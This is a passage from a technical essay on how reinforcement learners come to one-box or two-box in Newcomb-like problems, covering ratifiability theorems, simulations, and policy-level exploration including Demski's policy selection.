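The argument also assumes that the reward is the learner's actual winnings. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent whose reward comes from an overseer. The agent's own way of choosing determines what it does if the overseer sees the winnings, but the overseer's method determines this if the overseer sees only the action and has to estimate the winnings. For example, an overseer who uses causal decision theory would treat the box as equally likely to be full after either action, so they would always score two-boxing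 5 higher. An agent trained on those scores would learn to two-box however much it explored.

### Kosoy's claim about every learner

In a 2019 comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Vanessa Kosoy used a similar argument to claim that any reinforcement learner will converge to one-boxing. She argued that the agent sees money follow one-boxing and has no separate access to physical causes, so it models one-boxing as the cause of the money and picks the action that its model favours.

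The claim fits an action predictor, but "any" is too strong, since the greedy learner never observes money following one-boxing and so has no data to learn that model from. Kosoy later says she is interested in algorithms that guarantee a level of performance. An algorithm with a good enough guarantee for this game could not be greedy in this way.

Her replies also limit the claim to certain predictors. When another commenter asked about a predictor much slower than the agent, Kosoy answered that the agent will learn to one-box if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, because the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, she expects the agent to learn to two-box. A fast enough predictor could run the code and foresee every action, but one too slow to do so presumably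 makes the same forecast whatever the agent does in a given round, so the agent learns from experience that two-boxing earns 5 more.

Kosoy uses "converges" to describe what an agent does as it becomes more patient, with rewards in later rounds counting almost as much as the current one, rather than how it settles down after many rounds. When the other commenter described an agent that cares too little about later rounds to give up 5 now, she agreed that it should two-box. So with a predictor that learns from past choices, one-boxing depends on patience as well as exploration. With an action predictor, one-boxing earns a higher reward in the same round, so even an agent that doesn't care about the future can learn it.

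### An early test with repair robots

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated learners in a game of this kind. In their story, a robot and a human in a small submarine each face a leaking oil well and can't communicate. The robot's payoffs are all costs:

| Robot's choice | Forecast: human repairs | Forecast: human doesn't repair |
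|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Don't repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Adding 4,000 to each number and dividing by 200 gives the familiar 10, 0, 15 and 5. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing, and the threshold is again an accuracy of 0.75. The simulated opponent is an action predictor because its accuracy is the same whichever action the robot takes.

The main learner used SARSA, an update rule that adds the discounted estimated value of the learner's next action to each reward. Its learning rate was 0.1, its discount factor 0.9 and its exploration rate 0.1. For comparison, a second learner kept average payoffs and a third calculated expected rewards directly. Meyer and colleagues varied the predictor's accuracy, let the agents play 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs.

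Both learners repaired when the accuracy was high and didn't when it was low. At about 0.75, the SARSA learner chose more or less at random, while the learner with average payoffs stayed closer to the calculated solution.

The constant learning rate probably explains much of this difference. On the 10-and-5 scale, when accuracy is near 0.75, prediction errors alone keep each estimate fluctuating by about 1 around its true value. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the true values differ by less than 1, so the estimates are often in the wrong order. Averages, by contrast, become steadier as trials accumulate.

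Meyer and colleagues also tested the scenario as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners stopped repairing when each robot received only its own payoff, but repaired when each received the sum of both payoffs. So the learners had no general tendency to cooperate. They one-boxed in the Newcomb version because the forecasts matched their actions often enough for one-boxing to earn more reward.

These results support the law-of-effect argument and Kosoy's claim for an action predictor. They are weaker evidence about how much exploration a learner needs, because the learner explored at the same rate throughout and there was no greedy learner to compare it with. A greedy learner might have produced the same results. If the estimates started at zero, a common default, they were higher than any payoff in the game, and the learner would have tried both actions without random exploration.

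Later simulations have not filled that gap. Bell and colleagues studied learning in other games, where the environment responds to the learner's policy. Aryal and colleagues simulated Newcomb's problem, but their program did not need to explore. A direct test would run the repair game with greedy, fixed-rate and 1/t learners, all starting with estimates below the payoff from two-boxing.

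## Why random single actions still lead to two-boxing when the policy is predicted

A learner that keeps exploring eventually discovers that one-boxing earns more against an action predictor. It can't learn this from single exploratory actions against a policy predictor, because one-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, where p is the learner's probability of one-boxing.

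Bell and colleagues prove that this limits where a learner's policy can settle. Their proof uses ratifiability, an idea from philosophical decision theory.

### Ratifiable policies

Let q(a | π) be the expected reward of action a when the learner follows policy π and the predictor knows π. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest q(a | π) of all actions, including those that π never takes. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same q(a | π). A policy that always takes the same action is therefore weakly ratifiable.

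In Newcomb's problem, any policy that one-boxes with positive probability sometimes takes the worse action, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action. Policies that mix the two actions are neither strongly nor weakly ratifiable.

Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, has a different structure. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if Death is in the same city. In Bell and colleagues' version, he gets 10 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man. If he stays with probability d, staying earns 10(1 − d) on average and fleeing earns 10d. These are equal only when d is 1/2, so tossing a coin is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, earning 5 on average, whereas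 a man who always chooses the same city gets 0.

In the coordination game, the learner plays with a partner who draws an action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. If the policy chooses a with probability x, choosing a earns 2x on average and choosing b earns 1 − x. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable.

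| Game | Strongly ratifiable | Only weakly ratifiable | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box | Always one-box | Always one-box |
| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time | Always stay, always flee | Choose each city half the time |
| Coordination game | Always a, always b, or a with probability 1/3 | None | Always a |

The three strongly ratifiable policies in the coordination game average 2, 1 and 2/3. No policy in that game can average less than 2/3, so ratifiability does not guarantee a good result.

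The best policy may not even be weakly ratifiable. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, but both lose 100 times the squared difference between the learner's probability of taking the first action and 1/2. The best policy takes the first action with probability 101/200 and averages about 0.5. It mixes two actions with unequal rewards, so it isn't weakly ratifiable. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action and averages −24.

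### Where a learner can settle

Theorem 2 of Bell and colleagues makes two assumptions about the learner. It must be greedy in the limit, so that the actions it takes almost always have the highest estimate or very nearly so. Its estimates must also be accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges to some π, they approach the expected rewards under π. The theorem states that if the policy of such a learner converges, the policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable. (With more than one state, this applies to the states that the learner visits infinitely often.)

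Suppose the policy converges to π, and some action earns δ less than the best action under π. The estimates approach the true values, so from some round onwards the estimate for this action is at least δ/2 below the highest estimate. A learner that is greedy in the limit takes such an action with probability approaching zero, so the action has probability zero under π. Every action that π takes is therefore one of the best under π.

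Suppose a learner's probability p of one-boxing converged to 0.3. Its estimates would approach 3 for one-boxing and 8 for two-boxing, and a learner that is becoming greedy would then stop one-boxing, so p could not stay at 0.3. If p converged to 1, the estimates would approach 10 and 15, and the learner would again move towards two-boxing. The learner has no reason to change only at p = 0, where the estimates are 0 and 5. This is a two-boxing equilibrium, but the learner's estimate for one-boxing is correct, because one-boxing earns 0 under this policy, whereas the greedy learner kept two-boxing against an action predictor because its estimate was false.

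The accuracy assumption is easy to satisfy. Bell and colleagues show that it holds for Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, the learner explores infinitely often, and its learning rates fall at a suitable speed, as they do when it takes plain averages. The theorem also covers learners that store their estimates in a neural network, provided those estimates become accurate.

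These methods were designed for ordinary Markov decision processes, where the best policy takes only actions with the highest value under that policy. This is not true in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing has the higher value even under the best policy.

If a learner stops trying some action, its estimate for that action can stay wrong. Theorem 5 covers this case by requiring accurate estimates only for actions the learner takes infinitely often, and it shows that the limiting policy is weakly ratifiable. The learner can then end up one-boxing. A greedy learner that happens to one-box in round 1 finds the box full, and if its estimate for two-boxing starts low enough, it never tries two-boxing and earns 10 every round. Exploring infinitely often would rule out this outcome, since a habitual one-boxer earns 15 each time it tries two-boxing.

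Theorem 3 guarantees that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions are continuous in the policy. For any policy, we can hold the environment fixed as it would be if the learner followed that policy. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which has at least one best policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some policy is among the best for the environment held fixed in this way under that same policy. In Newcomb's problem, holding the environment fixed means the chance that the box is full doesn't change with the learner's action. Two-boxing is best whatever that chance is, so the fixed point is to always two-box.

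Such a policy may not exist without continuity. Suppose Death always goes to the city that the man is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. Whatever the man's policy, he sometimes goes to the city where Death is waiting, although the other city would be safe.

### A softmax learner as it cools

The gap of 5 between the two actions makes the softmax learner's behaviour easy to calculate. Suppose its estimates are accurate for its current policy. The term 10p appears in both estimates and cancels out of the softmax formula, so at temperature β:

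p = 1 / (1 + exp(5/β))

| Temperature β | Probability of one-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.438 | 7.19 |
| 5 | 0.269 | 6.34 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 5.38 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 5.03 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 5 |

Cooling lowers the average reward here, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it raises the reward once the estimates are accurate, because the learner chooses the worse action less often. A learner at a high temperature earns more only because its randomness makes it one-box more often, and even at extreme temperatures it one-boxes no more than half the time. Slower cooling delays the reward's decline towards 5 but doesn't prevent it.

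### Running averages after a random start

A learner's estimates lag behind its policy because they include rewards from rounds when it behaved differently. For example, a learner that keeps plain averages might choose at random for its first 1,000 rounds, taking each action 500 times. With p at 0.5, its estimates come out near 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. If it then becomes ε-greedy with an exploration rate of 0.1, it prefers two-boxing, so p drops to 0.1. From then on, one-boxing earns 1 on average and two-boxing earns 6.

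| Rounds after the random start | Estimate for one-boxing | Estimate for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.33 | 7.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.33 | 6.21 |
| 100,000 | 1.19 | 6.02 |

Both estimates fall because the learner now one-boxes less often, but the estimate for two-boxing stays higher, and the learner's choice depends only on which is higher. If the exploration rate later falls slowly to zero, the estimate for one-boxing approaches 0 and the estimate for two-boxing approaches 5. Two-boxing never earns less than 5, so its average can't fall below 5. Once the average for one-boxing is well below that after many trials, the learner will in practice keep two-boxing, because only an extraordinary run of full boxes could bring it back to one-boxing.

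Cutting exploration sharply after the random start can produce a different result. Suppose the learner happened to find a full box in 260 of its 500 one-boxing trials, for an average of 5.2, and the exploration rate then drops straight to 1/t. The learner makes very few further one-boxing trials, so that average hardly changes, while thousands of rounds of two-boxing at 5 each lower the two-boxing average from 10. After roughly 14,000 rounds the two averages cross, and the learner switches to one-boxing and finds the box full. With more exploration, empty boxes would have brought the one-boxing average below 5 long before then, and the learner would have kept two-boxing.

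### A learner that keeps returning to one-boxing

A direct calculation from the model shows that a learner already in the habit of one-boxing may keep one-boxing nearly all the time, even if it explores infinitely often. Theorem 2 implies that such a learner's policy can't converge to one-boxing, but the policy need not converge at all.

Suppose an ε-greedy learner with plain averages and a small, falling exploration rate has one-boxed 100 times, found the box empty once, and never two-boxed. Its estimate for one-boxing is then 9.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume from here on that the box is full whenever the learner's greedy action is one-boxing and empty whenever it is two-boxing. This is nearly always true at a low exploration rate.

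| Two-boxing trial | Why the learner two-boxes | Reward | Estimate for two-boxing afterwards | Greedy action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploration | 15 | 15 | Two-boxing |
| 2 | Highest estimate | 5 | 10 | Two-boxing |
| 3 | Highest estimate | 5 | 8.33 | One-boxing |
| 4 | Exploration | 15 | 10 | Two-boxing |
| 5 | Highest estimate | 5 | 9 | One-boxing |
| 6 | Exploration | 15 | 10 | Two-boxing |
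| 7 | Highest estimate | 5 | 9.29 | One-boxing |

Between trials 3 and 4, and again between 5 and 6, the learner one-boxes for long stretches, earning 10 a round. Each exploratory trial of two-boxing then earns 15 and makes two-boxing look better. The learner switches, the predictor foresees the new policy, and the next round of two-boxing earns only 5. That usually makes the learner switch back, though later it occasionally takes an extra round.

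This cycle repeats for as long as the learner explores, so p keeps jumping between nearly 1 and nearly 0 and never converges. But the jumps become rare. With an exploration rate of 1/t, the expected number of exploratory rounds between round 100 and round 1,000,000 is about 9. Including the rounds of two-boxing that follow them, the learner two-boxes about 20 times in nearly a million rounds. Its frequency of one-boxing approaches 1 and its average reward approaches 10. A typical excursion doesn't reduce the total reward, since its rewards of 15 and 5 equal the total from two rounds of one-boxing.

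The cycle favours one-boxing because this learner one-boxes almost entirely out of habit, when the predictor expects it. Its average reward for one-boxing therefore measures what a habitual one-boxer earns. In the random start, by contrast, the opaque box was empty in half of all one-boxing trials.

A learner can lose the habit of one-boxing more easily when it has few one-boxing rewards on record. Suppose it has one-boxed only once, for a reward of 10, before it first explores two-boxing and gets 15. It switches to two-boxing, and before it can switch back, it explores one-boxing and finds the box empty. Its average for one-boxing drops to 5. Its average for two-boxing falls towards 5 but never reaches it, so the learner keeps two-boxing. If it had already received 100 one-boxing rewards, the same empty box would lower the one-boxing average by only about 0.1.

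A softmax learner's high estimate for one-boxing may also fall. Its action probabilities change gradually with its estimates, so when the gap between the two estimates is small compared with the temperature, it takes each action about half the time. One-boxing then earns about 5, and this pulls down an average that used to be near 10.

Theorems 7 to 9 of Bell and colleagues help check the calculation. They apply when a learner faces a single state and its exploration rate goes to zero. They concern how often the learner takes each action in the long run, whether or not its policy converges.

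If these frequencies converge, Theorem 7 implies that all actions with a positive long-run frequency earn the same amount when the learner always takes them. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the long-run frequency of one-boxing must be either 0 or 1, and the cycling learner approaches 1.

Theorem 8 applies only when several actions have positive long-run frequencies. For each of these actions, some other action must earn at least as much when the learner habitually takes the first, or the learner could get stuck on it. An ε-greedy learner in Death in Damascus meets this condition. It can't converge to the only ratifiable policy, because it never mixes evenly between the cities, but it can alternate between long stays in each. When it habitually goes to one city, going to the other would earn 10 instead of 0.

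Theorem 9 concerns an action that the learner keeps trying but takes with a long-run frequency of zero, as the cycling learner does with two-boxing. Let U be the reward from the main habit, here 10. If nearly all the exploratory trials take place under the main habit, then the action either earns no more than U in those trials or earns less than U as a habit of its own. Two-boxing meets the second condition, since it earns 15 in exploratory trials but only 5 as a habit. A learner that almost always two-boxes is also consistent with the theorem, because its U is 5 and exploratory one-boxing earns it 0.

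The theorems thus allow both outcomes, and the learner's early history can determine which one occurs. A learner that explores single actions won't inevitably two-box, but once it has settled on two-boxing, such exploration can't lead it back to one-boxing.

### Experiments in other games

Bell and colleagues also tested their learners in games other than Newcomb's problem, including Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. If the learner flees to Aleppo with probability x, going there earns 10 − 5x and staying in Damascus earns 10x. These are equal at x = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one, with an average payoff of about 6.67. The asymmetry makes success easier to recognise, because a softmax learner at a very high temperature would choose each city half the time whatever the payoffs.

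The softmax learner's temperature in round n was n to the power −α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. A learner stuck on always going to Aleppo would have an estimate near 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each multiple of 0.025 in α. The success rates had a kink at 0.5, so they ran another 510,000 simulations for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, and concluded that the kink was real.

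The learner reliably reached the ratifiable policy if it cooled slowly enough. At α = 0.3, the rate used in the single run plotted in detail, the temperature is still about 0.08 after 5,000 rounds. At α = 0.5 it is about 0.014. A learner that cools too fast can stop visiting Damascus while its estimate for staying is still too low. Slow cooling therefore helps in this game, where the ratifiable policy is also the best, but in Newcomb's problem the ratifiable policy earns only 5.

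The other main test was loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each action with the same probability as the learner, who gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to play all three actions equally often, which averages −3, the worst of any policy in the game. A learner that always plays rock draws every round and gets 0, but this policy isn't strongly ratifiable because playing paper against an opponent that always plays rock would earn 1.

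Bell and colleagues plotted five runs of a softmax learner with a temperature of 1/log t and five of an ε-greedy learner with a fixed exploration rate of 0.01, both using plain averages. The ε-greedy learners switched favourite actions, and each phase lasted longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax policies never converge in this game, and that even the action frequencies of ε-greedy learners don't converge. They haven't proved either claim, and five runs of each learner can't show what happens in the limit.

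In the Repellor Problem, a game built to prove non-convergence, each of three actions earns more when the learner often takes the next action in a fixed cycle. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, each action also earns a bonus that grows with its own probability. The only ratifiable policy is to take all three equally often. Near that policy, however, the most likely action tends to earn the most, so a softmax learner moves away from the policy. By Theorem 6, the learner's policy almost surely never converges under mild conditions on exploration and learning rates. A game can therefore have a ratifiable policy that a learner doesn't reach.

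### Is the two-boxing learner making a mistake?

Philosophers proposed ratifiability as a requirement of rational choice long before it was applied to learning programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey added it to evidential decision theory to make that theory agree with causal decision theory. It requires that a decision still look best given the evidence the decision itself provides. Deciding to one-box is evidence that the opaque box is full, and if it is full, taking both boxes is better, so only two-boxing meets the requirement. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability doesn't make the two theories agree in every case.

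An example in *Back to ratificationism?* shows the appeal of a ratifiability requirement. A player can open either a white box or a black box, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the white box contains $1 million. The white box's expected value is therefore about $500,000, more than the black box could hold. But choosing the white box would show that the predictor had almost certainly put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black box. Standard causal decision theory recommends the white box if it ignores this evidence, but a ratifiability requirement rules that choice out.

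The requirement doesn't always single out one option. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable unless the man can toss a coin that Death can't predict. The coordination game has several ratifiable policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett to measure an option's degree of ratifiability by how much better it is than the alternative, given that one chooses it. With the amounts used here, one-boxing scores 10 − 15 = −5 and two-boxing scores 5 − 0 = 5. In the coordination game, a scores 2 and b scores 1. The proposal therefore recommends the better convention in the coordination game, but two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

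Defenders of two-boxing also answer the objection that one-boxers end up richer. David Lewis's *Why Aincha Rich* replies that two-boxers never had the choice of a million, because it wasn't in the box when they chose. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, describes this kind of reply as standard even for repeated play, where most one-boxers end up rich and most two-boxers comparatively poor. Two-boxers accept those results but deny that one-boxers are richer because they choose better. In *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica agrees that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she chose correctly. Adam Bales argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the argument from riches doesn't resolve the debate.

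The causal theorist's argument applies to each round of the two-boxing equilibrium. The learner's policy is fixed at p = 0 and the predictor has left the box empty, so one-boxing would earn 0 instead of 5, and no single choice to two-box is a mistake.

An evidential decision theorist could agree, if the learner knows its own policy. With the amounts used here, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected reward only if a full box is more than 50 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes deliberation as a process in which a person gradually learns their own inclinations. As they do, the choice itself carries less additional information, and this difference in probability shrinks.

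In an earlier model by Brian Skyrms, a person deliberating about Newcomb's problem can get stuck in indecision, almost sure to one-box. The model assumes that the choice stops carrying additional information only when the person is certain what they will do. Huttegger argues that someone undecided between two options that look equally good can still learn more about themselves. Once he allows for this, deliberation in his model always leads to two-boxing. Deliberation may not lead to two-boxing if the predictor knows more about how the person chooses than the person does.

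This condition distinguishes the two predictors. If the learner knows p and the policy predictor knows only p, the action the learner draws is no further evidence about the box. An action predictor that knows the random seed has information the learner lacks, so the action remains evidence even when the learner knows p.

Someone who judges the learner by the value of its policy can reply that its updates also determine the policy the predictor will respond to in the next round, and that always one-boxing earns twice as much. Lewis's point that the player never had a choice about the million applies to a box that is already filled, but not to the learner's future boxes, whose contents depend on what its policy becomes. Moving p from 0 to 1 causes those boxes to be full, so a causal decision theorist has an ordinary causal reason to want a learning rule that does this.

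By the standards of causal decision theory, each choice to two-box can therefore be rational even though the learner prepares badly for later rounds, because its updates compare actions under the current policy and never compare policies. If the learner's purpose is to collect reward, the two-boxing equilibrium is a failure of its learning rule.

Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors is another reason not to treat ratifiability as the goal of learning. Its only strongly ratifiable policy loses 3 a round on average, while always playing rock loses nothing. A designer who wants reward would have the learner always play rock, whichever decision theory they accept for single choices.

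## Exploring whole policies instead of single actions

A learner that compares actions under its current policy finds that two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing at every p, even though the policy's value, 5 + 5p, rises with p. To discover this, the learner has to vary p, let the predictor respond to each new value, and credit the reward to the policy, regardless of which action it drew.

### A learner that scores policies

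The procedure below does this against a policy predictor. It treats each candidate policy as one arm of a bandit.

1. List some candidate values of p, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Keep each candidate in force for one block of rounds, drawing every action from it, and record the average reward.
3. At the start of each later block n, draw a candidate at random with probability ε(n). Otherwise take the candidate with the highest average so far.
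4. Keep that candidate in force for the whole block, then add the block's reward to its record.
5. Repeat, letting ε(n) fall slowly towards zero, for example as 1/n.

| Candidate p | Average from the opaque box | Average from the transparent box | Policy value | Loss compared with always one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
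| 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In a block at p = 0.5, two-boxing rounds average 10 and one-boxing rounds average 5. A learner that estimates action values would therefore favor two-boxing. The policy learner records only the block's overall average, 7.5, and compares it with the higher averages of other blocks.

Blocks of 100 rounds rank the candidates fairly reliably. A block's average has a standard deviation of 0.56 at p = 0.5 and 0.48 at p = 0.25 or 0.75, while the expected averages of neighbouring candidates differ by 1.25. Always one-boxing yields exactly 10 per round. A block at p = 0.75 averages more than that in fewer than one case in 200, and later blocks correct any resulting misranking.

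Long blocks aren't strictly necessary here, because a policy predictor responds to the new p at once. Even one-round blocks would produce the right averages eventually. (Block length matters much more when the predictor has to notice the change from the learner's past choices.)

With ε(n) = 1/n and blocks of 100 rounds, the learner loses 1,250 in its first pass through the candidates, compared with always one-boxing. In the rest of a million rounds, it makes about 7.5 exploratory blocks and loses 250 on average in each. Its total loss is about 3,100, or 0.003 per round. A learner in the two-boxing equilibrium would lose 5,000,000 over the same rounds.

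### When the average loss goes to zero

If the learner tries every candidate infinitely often, and each candidate earns the same average reward whenever the learner uses it, the recorded averages approach the policy values. From some block onwards, the best candidate has the highest average, and the learner leaves it only to explore. The share of exploratory blocks goes to zero, and each loses a bounded amount of reward, so the average loss approaches the gap in value between the best candidate and the best policy overall.

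This applies Oesterheld's law-of-effect argument to policies instead of single actions. The argument assumes constant odds, an assumption that fails for single actions against a policy predictor but holds for policies.

The gap is zero only if the list contains an optimal policy. If the list left out p = 1, the learner above would settle on p = 0.75 and lose 1.25 per round forever. A finer list reduces this loss to at most 0.05 per round if some candidate lies within 0.01 of p = 1.

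That reasoning assumes that similar policies have similar values. Against a predictor that fills the box whenever p is above one half, the five candidates earn 5, 3.75, 2.5, 11.25 and 10, so the learner settles on 0.75 and misses the nearly 12.5 available just above one half. In Death in Damascus, a learner choosing only between "always stay" and "always flee" earns 0 however long it explores, because the best policy, a coin toss, is not among its options.

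Policy learners, like learners with action values, can stop exploring too soon. A greedy policy learner may stay at p = 0 forever, and an exploration rate of 1/n² falls too fast to rule this out.

At a rate of 1/n, the learner tries every candidate infinitely often, but very slowly. With five candidates, it can expect one more exploratory trial of any given candidate each time the number of blocks grows about 150-fold. At a rate of 1/√n, it corrects early mistakes much sooner. It explores in about 200 of the first 10,000 blocks and loses roughly 0.05 per round by doing so. This loss also goes to zero in the long run.

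### A predictor that sees only the mixture

The remaining condition is that the predictor responds to the candidate the learner is currently using. Suppose the predictor knows the learner's program, including how likely each candidate is, but can't see which one the learner drew. It then fills the box with probability m, where m is the average of p over the candidates, weighted by how often the learner uses each. A block at candidate p earns 10m + 5(1 − p) on average.

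If a learner currently favours always two-boxing and gives a tenth of its blocks to a random candidate, then m is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

| Candidate p | Score if the predictor sees the candidate | Score if it sees only the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 |

The second ranking is the reverse of the first and is the same for any m. In any one round, drawing a policy in secret and then drawing an action from it is equivalent to drawing an action with probability m. The earlier result about ratifiable policies also applies here, with the candidate policies as the actions and their mixture as the policy.

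Research on learners whose environment reacts to them usually assumes that this problem doesn't arise. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the assumption explicit. The learner draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy rather than to the mixture it was drawn from. If the predictor reads the learner's code, a designer could make this assumption true by having the program draw its policy before the predictor reads the code and store it where the predictor can see it.

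The predictor needn't see every draw. If it sees the candidate in a fraction s of rounds and otherwise goes by the mixture, a block at p earns

5 + 10(1 − s)m + (10s − 5)p

This rises with p when s is above one half. For a prize M in the opaque box and a sum K in the transparent one, s must exceed K/M. With Nozick's dollar amounts, the predictor would need to see only slightly more than one draw in a thousand, but the learner would need a lot of data to detect such a small advantage.

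### Selecting dispositions by evolution

Evolution, rather than a learner, can score the policies. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match players from two populations, predictors and "predictees". Predictors forecast a predictee's choice by observing its type. One type follows what Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle, taking its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utility, and one-boxes. The other type follows the Disconnection Principle, which ignores predictability, and two-boxes. When predictees are predictable, evolution favours the backtrackers. Albert and Heiner also use an explicit causal analysis to prove that this result doesn't depend on unusual causal assumptions.

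With the amounts used here, this could happen quickly. Suppose each type reproduces in proportion to its winnings, which are 10 for backtrackers and 5 for the rest. The ratio of backtrackers to the others then doubles every generation. If backtrackers start at 1% of the population, they are a majority after 7 generations and more than 99% after 14.

Selection acts on the total winnings of whole dispositions, so no individual in such a population has to experiment or change its mind. Mutation can supply the exploration by reintroducing types that have died out. But visibility matters as much here as it does for the block learner. If the predictors knew only the share x of backtrackers in the population, backtrackers would earn 10x and two-boxers would earn 10x + 5, so the two-boxers would take over.

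### Predictable exploration

The alignment researcher Abram Demski arrived at policy-level exploration by considering a different kind of agent. His essay *Predictable Exploration* concerns agents built on a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. These statements can be about what a program will output, so such an agent can assign probabilities to its own next action. It chooses by comparing the rewards it expects conditional on taking each action, and it needs some exploration to keep those expectations sensible.

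Demski argues that random exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, whereas in Newcomb's problem it needs to know what happens when it takes the action predictably. His first idea is therefore to explore with a pseudorandom source that others can easily predict, but he sees two problems with this.

If the agent can predict its own exploration, it already knows which action it will take. Its expectations about the other actions are then conditional on something it considers practically impossible, so they may be inaccurate. The block learner doesn't have this problem, because its scores are averages of past rewards and don't depend on beliefs about what it will do next. For example, it could announce in advance that it will try the next candidate on the list in every block whose number is a power of two, and the scores would still be correct.

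Predictable exploration of actions also works badly in games with other players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, another player who sees that the agent is about to cooperate may defect. The agent then learns that cooperating leads to a poor outcome and defects as well. In a comment under the essay, Demski adds that such exploration can teach an agent which single action to settle on, but doesn't help it find the right probabilities when it should randomise.

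To address the problem in games, he proposes exploring over policies that can depend on what the agent expects of the other player. One example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects the other player to. If it expects cooperation with probability 0.6, it might cooperate with probability 0.7. An opponent who can see that the agent is using NicerBot this time has a reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that the policy does well.

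Demski himself points out problems with this account. Some kinds of agent would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewd opponent might also defect on purpose to hold out for an even more generous policy, since its responses determine which policies the agent learns to use. This strategic defection can't happen in Newcomb's problem as long as the predictor follows a fixed rule, but it could happen wherever the "predictor" is a person with something to gain.

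### Choosing the policy early

Demski's remedy for an agent that can predict its own exploration is to have it choose a policy early in its reasoning. The inductor runs for a short time and picks a policy. It then runs for much longer, and the policy maps its later, better-informed beliefs to an action. The inductor can't predict the exploration at the early stage, so its conditional expectations at that stage remain usable. Anyone who computes for longer can predict the exploration and respond to it.

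Demski develops the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, published in December 2017. In one test case, Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out what it has forecast. An agent that does this before deciding will take both boxes. The predictor knows how such agents choose, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent does better if it chooses a one-boxing policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce that choice.

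How often the agent one-boxes depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the selected policy one-boxes with a probability just above 0.95, which would earn about 10.25 with the amounts used here. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predicted probability of one-boxing, the agent always one-boxes.

In XOR Blackmail, another test case, scoring actions goes wrong even if the predictor foresees the action itself. A rare disaster may be about to strike the agent. A blackmailer knows whether it will and can predict the agent. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Say the disaster has a 1% probability and costs 1,000, and the blackmailer asks for 10.

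| Policy | Rounds with a letter | Reward in those rounds | Average reward over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99%, all without a disaster | −10 | −19.9 |
| Refuse | 1%, all with a disaster | −1,000 | −10 |

A learner that averages the reward after each response to a letter finds that it loses 10 when it pays and 1,000 when it refuses, so it pays. But the disaster is equally likely under both policies, so the payments are wasted. A learner that scores whole policies also counts the rounds without a letter, and finds that refusing is better. Demski's early-stage agent comes to refuse as well.

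The agent must choose its policy before it knows what the predictor did, but if it chooses before its beliefs have settled, it may pick a foolish one. Choosing earlier relative to the available computing time lets the agent handle more problems but makes it learn more slowly. Demski offers no principled way to set the time and calls the method "just a dirty trick". The timing is clear for the simple block learner, which only has to fix p before the predictor fills the box.

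### Stable and optimal policies

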